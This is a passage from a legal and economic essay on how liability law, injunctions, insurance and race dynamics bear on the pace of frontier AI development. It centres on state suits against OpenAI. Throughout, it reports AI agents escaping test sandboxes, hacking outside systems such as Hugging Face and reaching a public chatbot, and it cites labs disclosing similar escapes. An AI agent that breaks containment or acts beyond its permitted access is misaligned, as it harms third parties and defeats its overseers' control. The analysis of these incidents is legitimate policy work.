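Bonta blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state can win either claim without proving that OpenAI worked fast. Speed mainly helps explain why the company would neglect its safeguards. An order would probably deal with isolation, monitoring and disclosure, but it could still slow OpenAI down, because having to finish safeguards before each test would delay testing.

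OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He is right that the problem is widespread. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have, and that Anthropic has disclosed four such cases during testing.

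The reply is a weak defence, though. A state can sue one polluter without suing the others, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry can be careless at once. If every laboratory knows that its agents escape, OpenAI will also struggle to call the July attack unforeseeable. The reply would be more useful if OpenAI could show that nobody yet knows how to prevent such escapes. The judge would then have no precaution to order, and would have to choose between letting the tests continue and stopping them.

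Critics of public nuisance suits say that states use them to avoid the limits of product liability. Oklahoma's supreme court agreed in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and held that the doctrine does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive to these suits. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. The critics' argument is weak against the claim over the July attack, because OpenAI had not sold the models involved, and a test that lets agents out onto the internet is more like a factory leaking fumes than a defective product.

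### Could a court order a developer to slow down?

The criticism is more relevant to the suits that eight states filed on 14 October, because they are mainly about ChatGPT, which is on sale. The states allege that OpenAI misled users and created a public nuisance by endangering their residents' health (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), carrying a Reuters story). The suits also discuss agents that broke out of their tests. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring, share large identical passages, and that Iowa's has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

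At least one state, Arkansas, has asked a court to stop OpenAI testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. Arkansas also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. Reuters attributes this second demand to the states as a group, but Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* notes that the remedies differ from state to state, so a demand in one complaint may be missing from another.

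In August, 15 states had already told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Their letter alleged that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated. The letter had no legal force, but if a judge granted Arkansas's request, OpenAI would have to obey or be in contempt of court.

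Florida has gone furthest. It sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and on 28 September it asked a judge in Highlands County to stop the company from developing any AI models without independent safeguards and approval while the case continues. The state called this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. The state's evidence included statements by people at OpenAI. The week before, Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control.

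OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida's motion. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that it did so after an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training sandbox. Judges generally grant temporary injunctions to prevent serious harm before a trial, so OpenAI can argue that there is no emergency because it has already stopped. Florida can answer that OpenAI may resume whenever its own staff are satisfied. A voluntary slowdown may therefore help a developer avoid an injunction, but it does not reduce penalties for past conduct. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

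A state that wins an injunction might still not control development elsewhere. Florida's statute makes such an injunction effective throughout the state, and Tom's Hardware doubts that it would apply beyond it. OpenAI could perhaps comply by keeping its newest models out of Florida. California is in a stronger position because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and the state complains about how the company runs its research there.

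An order against one developer also leaves its rivals free to continue. OpenAI responded to the states by asking for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This complaint is fairer about a halt than about a penalty, because a halt might send customers to a competitor that was running the same risk. But a court can order a halt without an agreement between competitors, so nobody needs an antitrust waiver.

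Another question is whether judges should decide these things. A judge in Faulkner County, Arkansas, hears from the two sides in one lawsuit and has no staff to evaluate frontier models, which may be why the state asks for outside monitors. The attorneys general say they could not wait for someone better placed. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait, because members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills on AI and most had not had a committee vote. JB McCuskey of West Virginia said the suits were not meant to impede the technology. That is difficult to reconcile with a request to ban self-improving models until OpenAI proves something that no laboratory can yet prove. No court has yet tested the states' allegations, including California's.

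### Abnormally dangerous activities

The attorneys general mostly allege that OpenAI behaved badly, but a victim does not have to prove bad behaviour under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The rule comes from the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In 1860, a mill owner's new reservoir in Lancashire burst into old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent engineers and did not know about the shafts. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that someone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

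The resemblance to an AI agent escaping from a sandbox is obvious, but American courts no longer apply Blackburn's words directly. Most use a test from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, writes for courts to adopt if they wish. The Second Restatement, whose section on the subject dates from 1977, lists six factors:

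- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on;
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Second Restatement of Torts lists several factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability, and no single factor is decisive. The Third Restatement (2010) reduced the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under both versions the judge decides whether an activity qualifies, so one ruling by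 a state's highest court could settle the question there for every developer. Some states have resisted the doctrine altogether. Texas rejected *Rylands* in 1936, in a case about salt water escaping from an oil company's ponds.

### Applying the test to frontier models

To decide whether strict liability applies, a court would first have to define the activity. "Writing software" is plainly not abnormally dangerous. "Testing a frontier model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, in a sandbox with a hole in it" sounds alarming mostly because of the hole, and leaving a hole is ordinary carelessness. The most plausible candidate for strict liability is an activity defined between these extremes, such as training and running models capable of serious cyberattacks.

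More than 80 losses of control suggest a high risk that something will go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of a high risk of harm, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran or how many of the incidents hurt anyone. On the size of the harm, Florida's motion quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying, "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026)). It also quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, on the risk of an irreversible loss of control. A judge may hesitate to rely on predictions of a disaster that has never happened. But the Second Restatement's commentary says that when the potential harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion, an activity can count as abnormally dangerous even if an accident is quite unlikely.

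Much of the argument would be about reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a chemical company had shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, in a railway tank car that leaked near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability. He reasoned that the chemical had not eaten through the car, so carelessness had probably caused the leak, and the threat of negligence suits was enough to deter carelessness. OpenAI could make the same argument about the July incident. If it could have run the test on computers with no physical connection to the internet, reasonable care would have contained the agents.

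That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, because it means the attack was avoidable, which is what California alleges. OpenAI's reply to California has the opposite implication. If every major laboratory has this problem, including careful ones, reasonable care may not eliminate the risk, which strengthens the case for strict liability. Bonta's complaint also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. On that evidence, a judge could reasonably apply negligence law to today's tests but decide differently about models built a few years from now.

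The two sides also disagree about whether training frontier models counts as common usage. More than a billion people use AI, but only a handful of companies train these models. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), California's supreme court applied strict liability to an exterminator whose cyanide gas had seeped into a pharmacy and poisoned a worker. Many people wanted buildings free of vermin, but only a few specialists used that gas. Developers would prefer to be compared with electricity companies. The Third Restatement's commentary treats power lines as common because they run everywhere, even though one utility owns them. That comparison might work for ChatGPT, but it is hard to apply to a model with no customers.

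Location matters less for AI than it did for Victorian reservoirs. Blasting is less objectionable in a desert than in a city, but a data centre's location has little bearing on whom an escaped agent can attack. A judge could treat an internet connection as the equivalent of a crowded neighbourhood. OpenAI has a good argument that its testing is valuable, because it tests hacking ability partly to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it. A rule that imposed liability only for harm during testing could lead developers to test less and release models they understand poorly. Strict liability would avoid this problem if it also covered harm after release, since a developer that had skipped the tests would still have to pay.

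Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell handguns, reasoning that selling a gun is a different activity from firing one. A developer that sells a model for others to run could rely on those cases, but a developer that runs its own agents is carrying out the dangerous activity itself. Alaska's supreme court applied the doctrine to harm caused by thieves in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). In 1973 the thieves had blown up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings more than two miles away, and the court held those responsible for the explosives strictly liable. If a court put frontier models in the same category as explosives, a developer could be liable for an attack by someone who had stolen an unreleased model, however good the developer's security was.

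### Weil's case and the replies

Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models exposes strangers to some danger even when the developer takes every precaution a court would require, and that negligence law leaves the strangers to bear that remaining risk. He wants courts to treat the activity as abnormally dangerous, which would make the developer strictly liable, so that it pays for the harm even if it was careful. A company that expects to pay for all such harm also has a reason to take less risk. Weil presents this as an extension of existing doctrine, and no court appears to have adopted it. The attorneys general have not relied on it in their main claims either. Nebraska's complaint uses the similar phrase "unreasonably dangerous activities", but to allege recklessness, which a plaintiff does not have to prove under strict liability.

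Ramakrishnan's objection, that strict liability would make chatbots refuse too many harmless requests, is much less persuasive for models that have not been sold. An agent in a sandbox has no user who would be harmed by a refusal, such as someone who needs to know the dose of a medicine. Developers would lose some convenience and research speed, and the public would lose only indirectly, through later or weaker products. Even someone who accepts his case for a negligence standard for ChatGPT could therefore support strict liability for internal tests.

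Choi suspects that strict liability merely penalises developers who do not know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, and this objection is harder to answer. Weil can reply that such a developer can always wait, and that somebody has to bear the loss, so it should be the company that chose to take the risk and stood to profit from it. The Hand formula is meant to determine whether waiting would be a good use of society's resources, and strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer.

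The doctrine would also cover less harm than its supporters may expect, because it applies only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a logging company's blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their kittens. Washington's supreme court denied strict liability because people fear blasting for its flying debris and shock waves, not because its noise may frighten mink. If courts classed frontier models as abnormally dangerous because they can hack, the doctrine would not help a user who followed bad tax advice. The Third Restatement also requires physical harm, so companies that lost a week's sales in a cyberattack would usually be unable to recover, as under product liability. Hugging Face would first have to persuade a judge that an intrusion into its servers counted as physical harm.

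A developer that slowed down would still be strictly liable for any harm its activity caused, but the pace of the whole industry could affect whether strict liability applies at all. If the laboratories used a slowdown to develop containment that reliably worked, they could argue in court that reasonable care now eliminates most of the risk, so negligence law would be enough. Until then, their reasons for wanting to slow down help plaintiffs. Altman and Amodei have both warned that companies may be unable to control the models they are about to build, and a plaintiff would quote those warnings as evidence that the danger remains even when developers are careful.

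## How liability affects a firm's care and pace

Liability rules decide who pays after an accident, but they also influence what a developer does beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes between how much care people take and their activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity they do. For an AI developer, care includes how long it tests a new model. The paper shows that the negligence rule can lead people to take enough care and still do too much of the activity. If the pace of AI development is an activity level, negligence law will do little to slow it.

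### Care and activity level

Shavell's main example is a driver who might hit a pedestrian. Careful driving makes accidents rarer but does not prevent them all. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that remain, so he will go out on a whim without considering the small added risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he pays whenhe hits someone. He still drives carefully, because that reduces what he expects to pay, but he also skips trips that are worth less to him than the harm he expects them to cause.

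In Shavell's notation, a driver who takes care x and drives y miles gains a(x, y), and the expected harm is l(x) for each mile. Society does best when a(x, y) − y·l(x) is as large as possible. A strictly liable driver has to pay y·l(x), so his best choice is also society's. Under negligence, a driver meets the required standard of care and then maximises a(x, y) alone, so he keeps driving until another mile adds nothing to his gain.

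Comparing AI releases to driving can mislead, because people describe both careless and frequent releases as going too fast. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* explains that someone who drives at an unreasonable speed may well be negligent, whereas someone who drives a lot for little benefit will probably escape liability. A developer that cuts its safety testing from two months to one week is like the speeding driver, because it has taken too little care. A developer that releases four well-tested models a year instead of three is like the driver who drives a lot. Slowing down can therefore mean taking more care, by testing for longer, or reducing the level of activity, by releasing fewer models.

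Courts could in principle treat too much activity as negligent. Shavell thinks they avoid doing so because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. A jury could judge whether a developer skipped an obvious test, but it would struggle to decide how many frontier models should be released each year. Shavell also cites the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, who pointed out that even if courts set the right output for each company, too many companies might enter the industry, so limiting each developer's releases might still leave too many developers.

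The same reasoning applies to anything else the standard of care omits, such as research into safer technology, which is Shavell's example. If courts do not consider how much a company spends on inventing better precautions, the negligence rule gives it too little reason to invest in them. This matters for AI because supporters of pacing want the extra time for that kind of research.

Shavell found that the market can replace some of the missing incentive when the victims are customers who understand the risk. Diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning will consider that risk when deciding whether a meal is worth its price. A business buying a coding agent can likewise consider the chance that it will delete files. Victims who aren't customers, such as Hugging Face, can't respond this way. Strict liability supplies the incentive in their case, because the seller adds the expected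 cost of accidents to its price and people buy less.

Strict liability has its own weakness when victims can also reduce the danger by doing less. A hospital that expects compensation for every cyberattack has less reason to keep some machines offline. Shavell concludes that strict liability is better when controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. He thinks this explains why courts already apply strict liability to unusual dangers such as wild animals, whose victims are mostly going about their ordinary lives.

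Shavell later argued, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), that courts apply strict liability too rarely. He objects to the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because a dangerous activity can cause too much harm however common it is. If courts agreed, it would no longer matter whether AI developers resemble electricity companies.

### A worked example

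Suppose a developer can release up to four new models a year. The first would earn $10 billion, the second $7 billion, the third $5 billion and the fourth $3 billion. Without special care, each release has a 2% chance of causing a $400 billion accident, so its expected harm is $8 billion. Care costs $2 billion per release and cuts the chance to 0.5%, which reduces the expected harm to $2 billion. Care is worthwhile under the Hand formula, since spending $2 billion prevents $6 billion of expected harm.

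The table shows what the developer would do under five legal rules. Profit is what remains after the cost of care and any expected payments to victims. The total is profit minus the harm for which victims receive nothing. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Legal rule | Takes care? | Releases | Profit | Expected harm | Uncompensated harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | 4 | 17 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
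| Strict liability | Yes | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Exemption for making no more than three releases | No | 3 | 22 | 24 | 24 | −2 |
| Exemption for no more than three releases with verified care | Yes | 3 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Strict liability, but the developer can pay only $100 billion per accident | No | 4 | 17 | 32 | 24 | −7 |

Under negligence, the developer takes care to avoid having to pay for accidents. Once it has taken care, it owes nothing for any harm, so it makes every release that earns more than the $2 billion cost of care. The fourth release earns the developer $1 billion after that cost but causes $2 billion of expected harm, a net loss to society of $1 billion.

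Under strict liability, each careful release costs the developer $4 billion, half for care and half for expected compensation. The first three releases each earn more than that and the fourth does not, so the developer stops at three. This produces a total of $10 billion, and no other choice produces more.

Suppose Congress exempts from liability any developer that makes no more than three releases a year. The developer gives up the fourth release, as the law intended, but it also stops spending money on care because it will never have to pay for an accident. Its profit rises to $22 billion. The chance of an accident that year is about 6%, roughly three times the 2% or so when a careful developer made four releases under a negligence rule.

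If the exemption also requires an outside inspector to verify that the developer takes care, the total returns to $10 billion, as under strict liability, but victims bear the $6 billion of expected harm instead of the developer. The developer prefers this exemption to strict liability because its profit is $16 billion instead of $10 billion. But it would rather keep the negligence rule, under which a careful developer already owes nothing and can earn another $1 billion from the fourth release. In practice, juries make mistakes and trials are expensive, so a developer might accept the exemption if it expected negligence suits to cost it more than $1 billion a year despite its care.

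### What the example leaves out

The developer in the example has no rivals. If a competitor would sell a similar model to the same customers, dropping the fourth release might not reduce the expected harm. The example also leaves out benefits to users beyond the price they pay. If the fourth release gave users an extra $2 billion of value, society would gain a net $1 billion from it, but strict liability would still prevent it.

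The probabilities matter even more, because nobody knows them. If a careful release had a 0.2% chance of causing the accident instead of 0.5%, all four releases would be worthwhile. If the chance were 0.8%, only two would be. A legislature would need to know this probability to write a limit of three releases into an exemption, but even the developer can only guess it. Strict liability sets no limit, but it depends on the developer's guess being reasonable. An overconfident company will make too many releases under any rule that relies on its own judgment.

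Postponing a release until January moves its harm into the next year unless the developer uses the delay to make the release safer. The example holds the danger of each release constant, but supporters of pacing expect it to fall as researchers learn more.

When a precaution has a fixed cost, slowing down can reduce the care that negligence law requires. Suppose a secure testing facility costs $5 billion a year and prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm per release. A developer with four releases a year would be negligent not to build it, because it would prevent $6 billion of harm. With three releases, it would prevent $4.5 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer would not be negligent without it.

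### When a developer cannot pay

Strict liability works well in the example only if the developer can pay $400 billion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Such people take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

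If the developer in the example can pay at most $100 billion, a careless release costs it $2 billion in expected compensation. A careful release costs it $2.5 billion, with $2 billion for care and $0.5 billion in expected compensation. The developer therefore skips the care and makes all four releases, as it would with no liability, except that victims receive partial compensation. Expected harm rises to $32 billion, four times the figure under negligence for a developer that can pay in full.

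Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company escapes liability entirely instead of merely making it less likely. For example, a developer that could pay at most $120 billion would spend $2 billion on care under negligence, because this would save it $2.4 billion in expected damages. Under strict liability, the same care would save it only $1.8 billion, so it would not take it. Strict liability would make care worthwhile only if the developer could pay more than about $133 billion, and it would also give up the fourth release only if it could pay more than $200 billion.

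Legal limits on damages can also weaken a wealthy developer's incentive to be careful. In the hypothetical cyberattack that cost American businesses and patients $10 billion, product liability covered about $3 billion, because most victims had lost only income. If the same proportion of a $400 billion accident were recoverable, the developer would owe $120 billion, and strict liability would fail to make it careful, however rich it was. This is a serious problem for using strict liability to control large cyberattacks, unless the rules on lost income also change.

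Whether real developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of $20 billion, which he took to be the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could certainly pay it, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. Anthropic is now much better able to pay, because it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026. But Amodei worried about hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and investors might not lend to a company that had just caused that much.

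Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. Company leaders also care about future profits and about winning a race that some of them believe will decide humanity's fate. Competition already encourages them to fix frequent faults that annoy customers, such as invented facts, but gives them little reward for preventing a rare disaster. This is a fair correction to a theory that considers only money, but the sums he imagines are much smaller than a $400 billion accident would require.

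### Compulsory insurance

Companies that cannot pay for an accident also have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on damages they would never have paid. To address this, a government can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. The company then pays for the expected harm through its premiums, even though it could never pay for the accident.

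Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory liability insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and to discourage it when they cannot. Suppose the developer in the example has to insure against the whole $400 billion. An insurer that can check the developer's precautions charges $2 billion for a careful release and $8 billion for a careless one, so the developer takes care and makes three releases, as it should.

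An insurer that cannot check how careful a developer is has to charge the same premium either way, so the developer has no reason to spend $2 billion on care. The insurer expects this and charges $8 billion per release. Only the first release can cover that premium, so the developer makes one careless release a year. Society still does better than when the developer could pay only $100 billion and had no insurance, but it loses two worthwhile releases, and the one it gets is dangerous.

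Insurance on this scale does not exist. If the developer with $100 billion bought the $20 billion of coverage that Trout thinks possible, it could pay $120 billion, still less than the $133 billion it would need for strict liability to make care worthwhile. Insurance could do more for a small developer, because $20 billion might be many times its own assets.

Trout favours compulsory insurance for a different reason. He thinks a specialised insurer could do things that individual developers neglect, such as paying for safety research that benefits all of them and monitoring each one. Insurers have sometimes done this in other industries, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and taught policyholders to avoid liability through superficial compliance. He therefore wants a requirement that covers only catastrophes and that a developer could not meet with a captive, an insurer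 it owns itself. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own together. American nuclear operators already share the cost of large accidents in a comparable way. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which would benefit from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research.

Shavell compares several other remedies. A government could require every developer to hold enough assets to pay for a large accident, but this would exclude companies that could afford to pay for the expected harm. A small laboratory might be able to pay $2 billion in expected harm for each release but not hold $400 billion in assets. Courts could make a parent company pay for a subsidiary's accidents, which works if the parent has money and can control what the subsidiary does. Safety regulation can require care directly, but a company that obeys the regulations does not pay for the harm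 it still causes, so its activity level stays too high. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little money to lose, though prisons are expensive. Shavell thinks a combination of remedies would probably work best.

### What insurers offer and exclude

AI developers already have ordinary business insurance. Trout lists policies that might pay if an agent gave a client wrong information, injured someone through a physical product or, less often, worsened a data breach. Few mention AI, so whether they cover it depends on general wording that lawyers can dispute. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are covered silently, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times.

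Insurance may not fully cover large disasters. Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit how much the insurer will pay for any one error, however many people sue over it. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could easily fall under more than one of these restrictions.

In January 2026 the company that writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry published optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three versions. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, another removes only defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to a business's products and finished work. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents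 Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion, which covers claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". This wording may be difficult to enforce, because courts interpret ambiguous clauses against the insurer.

Not every insurer that obtains permission to exclude AI will do so. AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no immediate plans to use its proposed exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has written to insurers calling exclusions a "backward step" and saying it will advise clients to look elsewhere if insurers impose them.

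Insurers worry most about many losses at once. In *The coverage gap* (aicentral), Kevin Kalinich of Aon says that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not easily absorb thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a model that many businesses use. Insurance works by spreading independent risks, so that premiums from customers without losses pay the claims of those with them. A fault in one AI provider's model could cause losses for all of its customers at the same time.

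Some insurers sell AI cover, but the limits are small. A spokesman for Munich Re told *The Wall Street Journal* that its policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* reports that another specialist, Armilla, tests AI models before insuring them and may refuse to cover uses such as medical diagnosis or mental health.

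These tests show that an insurer can observe some of the care a company takes. A business that wants cover for a customer service chatbot has a reason to make sure it passes them. But an insurer that risks $50 million has little reason to pay to investigate whether a frontier model could cause a disaster costing billions. For now, insurance is more likely to improve chatbots than to affect the pace of frontier development.

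Insurers could still put some pressure on developers' executives. David Sacks suggested that if a company reported a safety problem under a voluntary industry agreement, its insurer could sometimes use the report to refuse cover for its directors' personal liability. This might make executives fix the problem, but it might also make them reluctant to report it.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

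Insurance and compensation cannot cover a disaster so large that no company could pay for it or no court would survive it. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. When a smaller accident reveals the risk of one, he wants courts to add punitive damages to the victim's compensation so that the developer pays for that risk too.

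Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a separate 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million from the accident and $1 billion from the catastrophe. Ordinary liability makes the developer consider only the $10 million. To make it consider the catastrophe too, a court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages if the accident happened, because a 1% chance of paying $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion.

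Such an award would require large changes to American law, because courts would have to punish a developer that might have been careful, and the award would be 100 times the compensation. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, in line with *State Farm v. Campbell*, the developer's expected payment would be about $100 million in all, a tenth of the expected harm from the risk it had created. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If experts persuaded it that the chance was 0.001%, the proper award would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion.

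Developers could also respond by preventing the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes that punitive damages apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. A developer that could have prevented an attack by training its agents not to deceive people would owe punitive damages, because the same training might prevent something worse. A developer whose chatbot gave a wrong dose probably would not. Courts would have to decide which precautions reduce both risks, and safety researchers themselves disagree about that.

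Even a developer that owed the right amount might be unable to pay it. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for one of his talks. The present market could not supply that insurance for the largest models. If a law forbade releasing a model without it, the shortage would slow even careful developers.

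### Liability in a race

Shavell's theory considers each company's decision in isolation, but several recent studies add competition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to those that concentrate on speed. In the mathematical model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each business that checks its AI's work pays the full cost, while others benefit from the methods it develops. If liability is weak, the effort businesses put into checking falls towards zero. Buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, so cheap, unchecked products drive out better ones.

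Which company in a supply chain is liable may matter less than people expect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The provider tends to invest too little in safety because its fees do not capture the full benefit. Making it liable for accidents leads to a similar outcome, since it can pass the cost on through higher fees. Tsoy studied everyday errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and the result may not apply to a catastrophe whose victims have no contract with anyone in the chain.

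*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a more alarming conclusion, that the size of a potential catastrophe doesn't affect whether developers race. In its model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy spends I and has a probability π of success, in which case it wins a prize V. If it fails, both players lose D. Going first is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I to a player, and letting its rival go first is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same either way, so each player races whenever V is greater than I/π.

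Suppose deployment costs $50 billion, succeeds with a probability of 90%, and would cost each player $1 trillion if it failed, whichever one deployed. Both race for any prize above about $56 billion. Someone who cared about both players' losses would wait until the prize exceeded about $278 billion. A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys would raise the $56 billion threshold, but Tan calculates that it would have to equal both players' combined losses, here $2 trillion, to make a player wait as long as it should. He concedes that nobody could put up that much for a global disaster. A $200 billion penalty would raise the threshold only to about $78 billion.

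Tan's proposal would need a smaller deposit than his calculation suggests. He wants developers to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. In his equations, however, a developer pays the penalty only when deployment fails, which happens 10% of the time in the example. If an uncertified developer always lost the deposit, $200 billion would be enough to raise its threshold to $278 billion. The rule would also work if a disaster left no court to sue in. It would depend on inspectors who could recognise a safe system, and Tan accepts that a developer might still give up the money if it believed that winning would bring total dominance.

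Competitors may sometimes slow down without any penalty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms whose AI advances at a speed they choose, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of what is safe, but both race if it is far ahead. So a lawsuit that takes five years to reach judgment may make firms more careful only after they have passed the point where they would willingly stop.

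Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the AI race might be affected by liability. His calculation assumes three laboratories and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. The laboratories complete the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The extra time helps because safety research continues while capabilities advance more slowly. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, a slower pace could increase the danger by prolonging the dangerous period.

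Gan attributes the excess speed to competition for a commercial prize and to each laboratory counting only its own share of the danger that its speed adds for all of them. His calculation does not include liability, but a liability rule would mainly affect the second cause, by making each laboratory count the danger to others. He reports how much of the gap between 75% and 4% closes when the prize is removed first, and the average over both orders of removing the two causes. Those figures imply that about 60% of the gap would close if each laboratory counted the whole danger while the competition continued. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25% instead, about 80% would close.

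This supports liability more strongly than Gan's emphasis on the prize suggests, but his assumptions favor liability. In his calculation, a catastrophe destroys everything the laboratories have, so a court could collect nothing afterwards. The developers would have to pay in advance, through insurance premiums or a deposit like Tan's. Gan also finds that a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down less than it does. A liability rule would apply to every developer a court could reach, including those that had never agreed to slow down, but a laboratory abroad might ignore it.

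## Proposals to limit or extend developers' liability

American lawmakers have proposed barring some claims against AI developers, allowing new kinds of claims, and replacing state rules with federal ones. Some of the proposals below would reduce what a developer owes an injured person if the developer had published certain documents or passed an inspection, but none would reduce it because the developer had slowed down.

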